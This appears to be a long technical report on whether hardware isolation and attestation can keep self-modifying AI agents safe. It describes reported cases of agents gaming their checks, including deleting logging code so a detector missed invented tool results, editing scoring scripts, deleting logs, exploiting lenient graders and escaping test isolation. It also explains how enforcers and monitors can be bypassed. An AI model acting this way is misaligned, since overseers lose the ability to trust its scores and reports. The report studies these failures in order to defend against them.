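# Can an AI system's self-modification be kept safe through hardware-enforced isolation and attestation?

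## The question and the hardware behind it

Some AI systems now rewrite the code around them and the notes they carry from one task to the next, and a few also alter the numerical weights they learned in training. Self-modification means any change that an AI system makes, or causes somebody else to make, to what determines its later behaviour. Hardware-enforced isolation uses features of a processor, or a separate security device, to keep some code and data inaccessible to everything else on the same machine. Attestation lets a remote party check which software the machine loaded, using a signature that only genuine hardware should be able to produce. Engineers developed both for ordinary computer security, with banks and cloud customers in mind. Whether they can also keep self-modification safe depends a good deal on what "safe" means.

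### An agent that edits its own harness

A coding agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that computes its output from its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. The harness is the ordinary software around the model: the prompts that open each session, the tools the model can call, its memory, and the code that controls when to run tests and when to stop. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes such an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, which it calls by another common name, the scaffold. A developer can freeze θ and let the agent edit Σ, which changes the agent's behaviour without changing its weights.

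Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tried this with very few restrictions. A model with frozen weights solved a batch of tasks, read the full records of its attempts, and then edited the harness it was running on. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a 49-line program grew to 524 lines over seven rounds and gained, among other things, a routine for compacting long histories and an independent review step. A fixed interface, which calls the model, executes its commands and records the run, stayed off limits.

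A company would probably want more than that off limits. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that a harness that can change must never control its own permissions, the program that grades it, or its audit logs. The audits they cite found self-improving agents weakening test conditions, suppressing error codes and editing scoring scripts when they had write access to those files. Other audits found that agents in commercial coding harnesses could delete their own logs. Shah and Kathrotia propose moving the graders and logs into read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox (the restricted environment in which it runs) and having the operating system enforce the restriction.

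This works only if the operating system enforces the rule. Operating systems are large and have flaws, which an agent might find. Anybody with administrator rights can also make a read-only file writable again, so an engineer in a hurry might relax the rule without anybody outside the company knowing. The case for hardware is that it can hold the rule where neither the operating system nor its administrators can reach it.

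### Why the question is practical in 2026

Self-modifying agents already exist. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* lists several research systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites its own codebase and tests the results on coding benchmarks.

The evidence from industry is less direct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive put the company's share at 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, but he was counting new code subject to engineers' approval, so the two figures are not comparable. Both are self-reported and cover all kinds of code, much of which may not affect how a model behaves.

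Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a more relevant example. It is a harness in commercial use, and Fortune (2026) reported that it writes about 90% of its own code. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review such work. This is still self-modification under the definition above, with people deciding which changes take effect.

It is uncertain how long people can keep doing that job. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if engineers cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they merge. The company's retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. The company adds that no system yet designs and builds its own successor unaided. But an editable harness becomes a problem well before a system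 can do that.

Agents have also left their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes models that got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal evaluations in July 2026.

### The building blocks

This report refers repeatedly to two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file yields a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash for the functions in current use. A developer who has stored the hash of an approved harness can therefore check later whether a copy is identical. The holder of a private key can use it to compute a digital signature for a statement. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the statement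 was signed with the private key and has not changed since, but not that the statement is true.

Cloud companies rarely give a customer a whole computer. A hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the memory of all the virtual machines. The host consists of the physical machine's operating system, hypervisor and firmware (the low-level software that ships with the hardware), and the people who operate them.

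The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the read-only log files in the example, it includes the whole operating system, the hypervisor if there is one, the firmware and the processor. A flaw in any of them can void the claim, so security engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory and code other software on the machine cannot read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, so the protection is meant to hold even if the operating system is compromised. Using a TEE removes the host from the trusted computing base, leaving the processor, its security firmware and whatever runs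 inside the TEE.

TEEs come in two main sizes. An enclave holds a single program, as in Intel's SGX, which appeared in 2015. A confidential virtual machine holds an entire operating system and the programs running on it, as in AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA. It is more convenient than an enclave because existing software runs in it with little change, but it puts the operating system inside the protected boundary. Nvidia added a comparable mode to its graphics processors with the H100 in 2022, which matters because large models run mostly on such chips.

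People often mention two other devices alongside TEEs. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component that stores hashes of the software a computer loads as it starts, and can sign that record. It does not run the user's programs or protect them while they run. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device, usually a plug-in card or a separate box on the network, that keeps cryptographic keys and uses them only under set rules. Payment companies use HSMs to check PINs. A few HSMs can run custom code, but most are built to manage keys.

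In the example, the company could use a TEE to run the approval gate, the fixed component that decides whether a proposed edit takes effect. Unlike an HSM or a TPM, a TEE protects a general-purpose program while it runs. The company could keep the key that signs approved versions in an HSM, where the agent cannot copy it, and use a TPM to record which software the machine started with.

Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what such a device is running. Bursell (2025), in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, explains the need for it with an example. He asks an acquaintance to run a program inside a TEE because he doesn't trust the man to leave it alone, and the man says he has used one. Bursell can't rely on that answer because it comes from the person he distrusts, so the evidence has to come from the chip. The chip takes a hash of what is in the TEE, called a measurement,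 and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. The manufacturer's key is the root of trust, which everyone has to assume is trustworthy.

The word "attestation" also has a looser meaning. RAND uses it for assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness or robustness. Hardware attestation in the strict sense contains measurements and a signature that identify software. Evidence about how that software behaves has to come from another source, so confusing the two meanings would assume an answer to the question of whether self-modification can be kept safe.

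### Whom the hardware was meant to keep out

A threat model is a statement of what needs protection, who might attack it, and what those attackers can and cannot do. Security claims make sense only relative to a threat model. For example, a good lock may stop a passer-by but not a locksmith.

Confidential computing is the commercial name for running programs in attested TEEs. Its threat model assumes that a customer has a program and data to protect, and that whoever runs the machine may be an attacker. Bursell, who heads the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's joint body, says that other programs on the computer, its operating system, its hypervisor and its administrators must not be able to look inside the TEE or interfere with it. Typical uses include letting several hospitals contribute patient records to one study, or several banks search jointly for money laundering, without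 showing their data to each other or the cloud provider.

The Consortium's scope covers attacks through the host's software and firmware, attacks on the attestation protocol and the ciphers, and simple physical attacks such as listening in on the memory bus. It leaves out invasive laboratory work on the chip, tampering during the chip's manufacture, and denial of service. Products vary in how much of that scope they cover.

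Confining a program is in one respect the opposite task, because the operator, here the software company, wants protection from a program it doesn't trust. Putting the whole agent inside a TEE would hide its memory from the people who want to watch it. Memory encryption also doesn't limit what the agent sends over a permitted network connection or which of its own files it rewrites inside the TEE.

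A trusted execution environment (TEE) is better suited to holding the approval gate, with the agent outside, than to holding the agent. An agent that took over the operating system would then be a hostile host, which is the attacker the chip designers planned for. It could still keep the gate from running, because TEEs are not designed to prevent denial of service. That would be tolerable if the machine refuses to load any edit the gate has not approved, because no edits could take effect while the gate was blocked.

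If the company has promised a regulator that it will not loosen the gate, the regulator has to worry about the company as well as the agent. Confidential computing was designed for cases where the operator is not trusted. An arrangement that holds against the agent may fail against the company, which owns the building and can open the server.

### The claims behind a "yes"

To say that isolation and attestation keep self-modification safe is to make three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

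In the example, the claim that the boundary holds means that neither the agent nor anyone else named in the threat model can alter the gate, the grader, the permissions or the logs except by the approved route. This is an engineering claim, and published attacks on the hardware are directly relevant to it.

Attestation lets an outsider check what runs behind the isolation boundary. Without it, customers and regulators have only the company's word, even if the boundary holds perfectly. The check requires genuine hardware keys and a verifier who knows which measurement to expect. Self-modification makes it harder to know the expected measurement, because a harness that accepts an edit has a new hash, which no longer matches the value on the verifier's list. Attestation also depends on the boundary, since an attacker who extracts the chip's signing key can forge the report.

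The third claim is that the code running behind the boundary is safe. Xu's experiment shows how this can be false even when the other two claims are true. Each new harness had to pass a few engineering checks: the edit touched only the harness, it changed something besides the notes, it stayed within a limit on new lines, and the result completed a trial run with a mock model. Xu chose these checks to keep the experiment working, which they do. But the accepted code could still do something nobody wanted, even if a TEE enforced every check and a signed report proved this to a regulator.

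Harmful edits can be made through permitted channels. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which poisoning even a few training tasks could induce a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules into its harness. Those rules switched off security checks, such as the verification of encrypted web connections, on later tasks that were not poisoned. The agent had permission to write rules into its harness, so it did not need to escape its isolation or forge a signature. The missing property is alignment, which means that a system pursues what its developers and users intend, even in situations nobody tested. If the gate had approved the poisoned harness, the harness's measurement would be on the verifier's list, and it would pass attestation.

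## What a self-modifying system can change

The company in the example has to know which changes must pass through its approval gate before it can protect that gate. If the gate checks only edits to the harness, an agent can still change its own behavior by writing to a notes file. A usable definition of self-modification therefore has to specify what belongs to the system.

### A definition wider than code

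An AI system's behavior at a given moment depends on its current input and its state, which is everything else that determines its response to that input. The state includes the weights, the harness, the standing prompts and the stored memory. Self-modification is a change to the state that would not have happened without something the system did.

A system can modify itself without intending to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent unaware that it can modify itself may do so by accident and perform poorly afterwards. For example, an agent tidying up a directory might delete its own configuration file.

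Published definitions draw the line in different places. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) limits the term to components that govern an agent's own learning and decision-making. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, list four components that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. They write one round of change as

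θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

where θᵢ stands for all four components (and not only for the weights), τᵢ is the record of what the agent did on task i, rᵢ is the feedback it received, and f is the procedure that produces the next version. An agent that could edit f would change how all its later changes come about. If it could influence r, it would affect which changes survive. Neither f nor r is among the four components, so a company that protected only those four would miss both.

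*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) divides self-modification into five axes: the update rule, the representation, the architecture, the computing substrate, and the scheduler that selects and approves edits. An approval gate that the agent can rewrite would fall under the scheduler.

The table below lists layers an engineer could identify in a real system, plus successor models and the system's surroundings. "Freeze" means the hardware can prevent a change, for instance by loading only files whose hash is on an approved list. "Record" means it can keep a log the agent cannot alter. The entries assume the hardware works as designed.

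| Layer | How it changes | Can hardware freeze it? | Can hardware record it? | What the hardware cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training adjusts the numbers, or a new file replaces the old one | Yes, on machines that load only approved files | Yes, version by version | What the new numbers make the model do |
| Harness code | The agent edits files, or patches the program while it runs | Yes for files; running programs are harder | Yes for files | Whether the new code is harmful |
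| Prompts and stored memory | The agent writes text that a later session reads | Yes, but read-only memory cannot store anything new | Yes, each write | What the text leads the model to do |
| Training data and reward | The agent writes training examples or influences their scores | Yes for the reward program and a fixed dataset | Yes, if the data pass through a protected machine | What the examples teach |
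| Tests that grade the system | The agent edits the tests or their inputs, or finds answers that pass without solving the task | Yes for the tests and their inputs | Yes, each run and score | Weaknesses in the tests |
| Successor models | The agent writes code or data for another model, or starts a training run | Only on machines under the same control | Only on the same machines | Anything trained elsewhere |
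| People and machines around it | The agent persuades somebody, or changes settings on other computers | Some machine settings, but no people | Yes for a signed approval | Why somebody approved |

Running programs need separate protection because an agent can change its code without changing a file. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which modifies itself by monkey patching, a technique that replaces parts of a program while it runs. The file on disk stays the same, so its hash still matches. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which reworks its own tools while solving a software problem. A company that wants a frozen harness would also have to stop the running program from replacing its own code.

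### Editing code while the model stays fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only harness code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice, so they tested each rewrite on coding tasks instead.

The first agent is a frozen model with just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and implements it to produce a new agent. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing Python projects, each new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The best go on to 200. Any agent that runs and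 can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved harness also worked with models not used in the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%. The gains came from changes to the code, so an inspector who checked only the model's weights would have found no change.

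In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to fix a fault. When its input grew long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the harness log special markers whenever a tool ran. Markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the detection code from the agent and told it not to change the markers.

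One agent, only two modifications into its lineage, removed the code that logged the markers the detector looked for. The detector then found nothing and gave the agent a perfect score of 2.0, although the model still invented tool results. Another agent scored 1.67 by somewhat reducing these inventions.

The detector relied on logging code in the editable harness, and the agent changed that code without touching the detector. Using hardware to keep the detector intact therefore wouldn't have helped. A company that freezes a test also has to freeze whatever produces the test's inputs. Hiding the detection code seems to help too, since Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of tampering more often when they left it visible. A TEE could help by hiding it.

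Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the choice of parents off limits to the agent. Later work is making more of the system editable. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the mechanism that generates improvements can also be modified, on the grounds that a fixed one limits what the system can become. This reasoning is sound about capability, but the change leaves less of the system for hardware to keep fixed.

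### Changing weights through training data

In SEAL (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Adapting Language Models*), the model's weights change but the code stays the same. The model writes its own training material, called a self-edit, which contains training examples or instructions for producing them, sometimes with settings such as the learning rate (how far each example moves the weights).

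The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A standard training routine then adjusts the weights to fit those statements:

θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ is the weights alone, SE is the self-edit, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning (ordinary training on examples). The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the program compares several self-edits, keeps the one that improved the answers most, and trains the model to write similar ones.

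Zweiger and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on its own statements raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored after training on data written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When it had to learn 200 passages at once, it scored 43.8%.

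A second experiment tested SEAL on only eight visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, which the researchers had selected as solvable, with five self-edits for each. With the outer loop, 29 of the 40 self-edits succeeded (72.5%), compared with a 20% success rate without it. With the best settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight puzzles. Testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, and SEAL's performance on earlier passages gradually declined as the model learned new ones.

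*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a self-edit could in principle be arbitrary code, including code that improves the scaffold around the model. SEAL limits self-edits to data and settings, which a fixed routine applies. A TEE could hold that routine and the reward calculation, and could prove that neither had changed. Every update would still change the weights, using data the model wrote.

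The questions that determine the reward currently come from outside the model. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions where none exist. That would make the method usable on far more text, but it would also let the model influence its own reward.

Some evidence suggests that self-training can erode safety. Shao and colleagues tested models from two systems that generate their own training data, and all the models scored worse on safety benchmarks after self-training. A third system, an agent for operating computers, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. None of the three systems was SEAL, and nobody had tried to make them unsafe.

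### A fixed kernel around an editable agent

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), an independent researcher's account from October, describes a research agent designed to rewrite itself without being able to change its own grade. The editable part, which he calls the genome, holds the prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons, and the instructions for the meta agent that proposes changes. The kernel, which the agent cannot write to, holds the scoring programs, the hidden tests, the archive of versions, the budget and the approval gate. (This kernel is ordinary software, unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) Ganesan puts anything the agent may legitimately want to change in the genome and keeps anything that would let it change its own grade in the kernel. The kernel also records tool calls itself, which closes the gap that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent had used.

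Each proposed edit comes with a statement of the evidence for it, the cause of the problem and the improvements it should bring. The gate first checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and rejects it if any kernel-owned file differs by even one byte. The kernel then runs the new version on three held-in tasks and two held-out ones, which play no part in developing edits. The edit fails if the score drops by more than 0.03 on either set, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel sets the edit aside for human review, presumably because such a jump is more likely to come from a broken test than from a better agent. The archive can restore any earlier version.

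Ganesan adds containment rules that don't depend on the model's cooperation. Each agent works in a fresh container (a restricted environment that the operating system sets up) with a read-only root file system and, by default, no network access. The containers never include kernel code, hidden tests, scoring programs or passwords. Once a run reaches its spending limit, it ends at the agent's next call to the model. Agents cannot publish anything, so Ganesan took every external step himself. But container software enforces these rules, so they hold only if the host machine isn't compromised.

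The gate has so far evaluated only one edit that the system derived for itself, which added four lessons to the playbook. The new version scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks against 0.927 for the old one, and both scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. The gate rejected the new version because it cost 2.02 times as much. The rule protecting kernel files has therefore never been tested on an edit that broke it. The edit also could not have triggered the review of large gains, which requires an improvement of 0.3, because the old version already scored 0.927 out of a possible 1.

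Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single iteration, through the answers they submitted and without altering the kernel. In one task, agents had to build the smallest possible neural network that could add numbers. One agent cut the parameter count from five to one by rewriting four parameters as constants in the code. In another task, agents searched telescope data for undiscovered planets and filled their catalogue with dubious events that the scoring rules rewarded. When Ganesan tightened the rules, the catalogue's score on the hidden test fell from 77.5 to 21.75.

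He admits that two of the hidden tests were exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them. The isolation worked, since no agent could read or change those tests, but the scores were still wrong. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports, which suggests that reading those reports is an easy safeguard.

Ganesan also ran the system in a mode where an agent writes the scoring program. In one run, the agent set the scale backwards, so a record-breaking result would have scored lower (0.364) than the existing record (0.455). Automatic checks on known cases, a second agent looking for flaws and an independent check of the result all missed the mistake, so freezing the scoring program would have preserved it.

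### Cases at the edge of the definition

An agent that writes itself a note has modified itself if it reads the note in a later session. Such notes can change its behaviour a great deal. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work through software tasks for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any notes, but only 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights stayed the same and nobody had planted anything in the memory. Perhaps notes full of advice on finishing programming tasks lead the agent to treat a harmful request as another task to finish.

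Learning within a conversation is harder to classify. A language model's answer depends on everything said so far, including its own earlier replies. If that counted as self-modification, every reply would qualify and the term would be useless. The definition above therefore treats the current session's transcript as input. Any part of it that the harness saves for another session becomes stored memory and belongs to the state. The distinction is somewhat arbitrary, since an agent that runs for weeks in one session could change a great deal without counting as self-modified. A company that relies on this distinction should limit how long a session can last.

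Suppose an agent commissions a new model on a rented computer elsewhere, leaving its own weights and code unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine also leaves the parent agent unchanged in an archive, and the edit produces a new agent. A definition of self-modification that left out successors would therefore exclude one of the best-known examples. It makes more sense to apply the term to the service that people use, so that the system has modified itself if the new model takes over the old one's work. The company running the agent could use its hardware to block the new model from loading on its own machines, but that hardware could not monitor what the model was doing on the rented computer.

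An agent that persuades an engineer to change it also counts as modifying itself, because the change would not have happened otherwise. The agent need not deceive anyone. In Ganesan's project, the search strategies offered to the agents were part of the protected kernel. After watching agents fail with the original strategies, he replaced those strategies by hand for mathematics and machine learning, and he reports that his changes were decisive for several results. The agents' behaviour therefore led him to change a part of the system they couldn't write to. An honest bug report works the same way. Hardware can check that an authorised person approved a change, but the approval looks the same whether the agent's argument was honest or misleading.

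### What to freeze

Even when the code is frozen, data can still change the system's behaviour. In SEAL the data changed the weights, while in the experiment with notes the data changed behaviour directly. The company could also freeze the weights, prompts and memory. The agent would then keep responding to a given input in the same way, apart from chance variation, but the improvement the company wanted would stop.

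How much it would lose is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their system in which the original agent did all the editing and was never improved itself. The resulting agents got better in the early iterations, but the gains soon tapered off. However, every discovery Ganesan reports came from the initial, unmodified genome. For some work, a strong model with good tools and a person adjusting the setup may be enough.

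Limiting edits is an alternative to forbidding them. Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a self-modifying learner can learn reliably from a limited number of examples, for any distribution of data, if and only if the whole family of predictors it could reach through its edits has bounded capacity. Capacity is roughly how many examples the family could fit whatever their labels were. In their example, a learner fits curves and may add a more complex term whenever this improves its score. Each addition looks sensible, but without a limit the learner can eventually fit any data, including noise, so a good fit no longer shows that it has learned anything. They propose accepting an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

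A protected gate could enforce such a cap, but the guarantee would be weak for a coding agent. If the weights are frozen and the harness is limited to 20 kilobytes (160,000 bits), there are at most about 2^160,000 possible programs. By a standard result, the capacity of that family is at most about 160,000. A guarantee based on that figure would require more than 160,000 test tasks, and Zhang and colleagues used at most 200 to score an agent during their run.

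The company would therefore have to use its judgement to decide which parts to freeze, much as Ganesan did. It could freeze the tests, the logs that feed them and the approval gate, and leave the prompts, tools and memory open to change. The agent could then keep improving, but changes to any of the open parts could also make its behaviour worse.

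## Isolation: what is protected from what

If the company runs its approval gate on the same server as the agent, the processor has to keep the agent from reading or changing the gate's memory, which it does by checking memory accesses while programs run. On an ordinary server, these checks protect the gate only if nobody hostile controls the operating system or the hypervisor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the gate even if someone hostile controls them, but chip makers did not design TEEs to confine the program inside.

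### How a processor keeps programs apart

A processor runs code at several privilege levels. On Arm chips, applications run at the lowest level, the kernel (the core of the operating system) one level up, the hypervisor above that, and the monitor, a small piece of firmware, at the top. Instructions that change the machine's protection settings work only at the higher levels, so an agent running as an ordinary application can ask the kernel to open a file but can't change those settings itself.

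The processor also checks where each program reads and writes. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using page tables. For each page of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, the tables record whether the program may read, write or execute it. If the agent's tables have no entry for the gate's pages, no address the agent can use will reach those pages. In a virtual machine, the processor then translates the address from the first tables again, using a second set that the hypervisor controls.

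These checks protect each level from the levels below it, but not from those above. The kernel writes the page tables for applications, so anyone who controls the kernel can open the gate's memory to any program. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can likewise expose a whole virtual machine's memory.

A TEE adds a check that neither the kernel nor the hypervisor controls. Suppose the gate runs in a confidential virtual machine and the agent has taken over the hypervisor. The agent changes the hypervisor's tables so that one of its own addresses points to the gate's memory. The translation succeeds, but the hardware also enforces which virtual machine each physical page belongs to. Depending on the design, the attempt fails or yields only encrypted data.

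Encryption also protects against someone who reads the memory chips directly. Inside the processor, the TEE's data are unencrypted, and only the access checks protect them. When the processor pauses a confidential virtual machine to run something else, the machine's registers, the small stores that hold the values a program is working on, also need protection.

### How the four main designs differ

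Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. The enclave shares an address space with the application that hosts it, and the application can enter the enclave only at points the enclave's developer has defined. Code in the enclave can't make system calls (requests to the operating system), so the application has to make them for it. Developers therefore have to split their programs into a part that runs inside the enclave and a part that runs outside it.

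The other three designs protect whole virtual machines. AMD announced the first of them, SEV, in 2016, according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025). SEV encrypted each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which a dedicated security processor managed. But a hostile hypervisor can do damage without reading anything, for instance by replacing a page with an older encrypted copy. AMD extended the design, mainly in response to attacks. SEV-ES protects the registers, and SEV-SNP adds a reverse mapping table, which tracks who owns each page to prevent such replays, as *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) explains.

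Intel's TDX relies more on software. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes a signed module that runs in its own processor mode, between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines. The hypervisor has to go through this module to create, schedule or manage those machines.

Arm's CCA divides the machine into worlds. Ordinary software runs in the normal world, and confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, run in the realm world. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) reports that a monitor runs in the root world, which uses a table to keep the worlds' memory separate. In the realm world, firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) isolates the realms from each other.

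| | SGX | SEV-SNP | TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Part of a program | A virtual machine | A virtual machine | A virtual machine |
| What keeps the host out | Processor checks on enclave memory, plus encryption | A key per virtual machine and a table of page owners | Intel's signed module and a key per virtual machine | The monitor, the RMM and a table of worlds |
| Must developers rewrite the application? | Usually | No | No | No |
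| Availability in early 2026 | On some Intel chips since 2015 | Major clouds | Production-ready | Not yet in production clouds |

The last row draws on *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) for the three virtual-machine designs.

### Protection in one direction

A TEE protects the program inside it but not the software outside, and SGX is the clearest example. The host application can't read the enclave's memory, but the enclave can read and write the application's. Intel gave enclaves this access to make sharing data easy.

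In *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX*, Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019) built a prototype of a malicious enclave that acted with all the privileges of its host application. Some researchers had thought such an enclave could do little harm, because it cannot make system calls and depends on its application for all outside contact. The prototype bypassed the application's interface to the enclave, even though the paper assumed that this interface was narrow and that the application had standard defences and no vulnerabilities. Malware of this kind could steal documents or send phishing emails in the user's name, and antivirus software couldn't inspect the enclave because SGX was protecting it.

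Intel told PortSwigger, in *Chip giant's hardware-based memory encryption feature open to abuse*, that the attack was outside SGX's threat model. It said SGX does not guarantee that an enclave's code comes from a trusted source, and it advised customers to use only trusted software. Schneier, in *Attacking the Intel Secure Enclave*, took the attack as a sign that the designers never imagined needing defences against malicious enclaves. Intel's answer is reasonable for a bank that runs its own program in somebody else's data centre, but it doesn't help a company that isolates a program because it might misbehave.

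*SGXJail* (Weiser, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) protected an application from its own enclave by moving the enclave into a separate process, where it could not reach the application's memory. The enclave and the application exchanged data through a small shared area, and the operating system blocked every system call from the enclave's process except one for coordinating with the application and one for exiting. The measured slowdown rose with how often the enclave called the application, from less than 3% at 10,000 calls per second of enclave computing time to about 11% at 50,000, and about 20% when the calls took as long as the computing itself.

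SGXJail depends on the operating system to keep the processes apart and filter system calls. That suits a home user who trusts the computer but not a downloaded enclave. The company could not rely on it, because the agent might take over the operating system. Weiser and colleagues also proposed a version in which the processor confines the enclave, but it would require changes to Intel's chips. *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) argues that this version is hard to deploy and that using a separate process for each enclave scales poorly. Neither version can help if the interface permits too much, for example by letting the enclave open any file.

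Confidential virtual machines avoid SGX's particular weakness because they do not share an address space with a host application. The hypervisor also still controls which devices they can use. This isolation is ordinary virtualisation, and it is only as strong as the hypervisor. The TEE's only addition is to prevent the host from seeing what the program is doing.

### Where to put the enforcer

The company can arrange the agent and the enforcer in at least three ways. The enforcer is the program that applies the company's rules about files, network access and edits, and it includes the approval gate.

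One arrangement puts the AI in a TEE and leaves the enforcer in ordinary software on the host. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a model's weights stay encrypted until the machine has passed attestation, and the host never has access to the unencrypted weights. This helps prevent an administrator from stealing them. But NVIDIA notes that the design does not protect against flaws in the application, and that whoever runs the machines can't assume a customer's program is harmless. It also lists the operator's ability to stop the program at any time as a limitation, though a company worried about its own agent would want that ability.

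Moving the enforcer into the same TEE as the AI agent protects it from the host's administrators but not from the agent. Both programs run on one operating system, so an agent that takes over the kernel can rewrite the enforcer's rules and logs. AMD and Intel partly address this with extra privilege levels inside a confidential virtual machine. Hecate, a research system for AMD chips, uses them to run a complete guest system under a trusted inner hypervisor, which can apply firewall rules the guest cannot change.

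In the third arrangement, the enforcer runs alone in a TEE. The table shows what the agent could alter in each arrangement after taking over the operating system it runs on. The last row concerns the host's administrators.

| | AI in a TEE, enforcer on the host | AI and enforcer in one TEE | Enforcer in a separate TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's running code and working memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
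| The enforcer's rules | Only by breaking into the host | Yes | Only through a flaw in the enforcer or the platform |
| The enforcer's logs | Only by breaking into the host | Yes, apart from copies kept elsewhere | Only through a flaw in the enforcer or the platform |
| Can the host's administrators alter the rules? | Yes | No | No |

The second column assumes an ordinary confidential virtual machine without the extra privilege levels.

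An enforcer that controls network traffic has to be the agent's only route to the network, and running it in a separate TEE does not ensure this. An ordinary virtual machine gets its network connection and disk from the host, so an agent that had taken over the host could give itself a connection that bypassed the enforcer, even though the enforcer's memory remained intact. The gate for edits is less vulnerable to this, provided the machine refuses to load anything the gate has not approved.

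### Airlock: a separate machine for the enforcer

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, closes off the other routes. It puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the enforcer in another, called the Airlock machine. It modifies Arm's RMM firmware so that the agent's machine can share memory only with the Airlock machine, not with the host. Once the firmware has accepted this restriction, neither the agent nor the host can change it while the machines are running.

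When the agent wants to open a web page, its request goes through the shared memory to the Airlock machine. The enforcer there checks the destination against a list the user has approved. If it is listed, the enforcer opens the connection from its own network interface and relays the data in both directions. The agent holds only fake passwords and access keys, which the enforcer replaces with the real ones in requests to approved sites.

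Files are protected in a similar way. The agent's whole file system is on a disk that belongs to the Airlock machine, which checks requests against rules about which paths the agent may read or write. The company could use these rules to make the harness read-only and give the agent one folder for proposed edits. The gate would run in the Airlock machine and copy approved edits into place. The rules would still apply even if the agent took over its own kernel.

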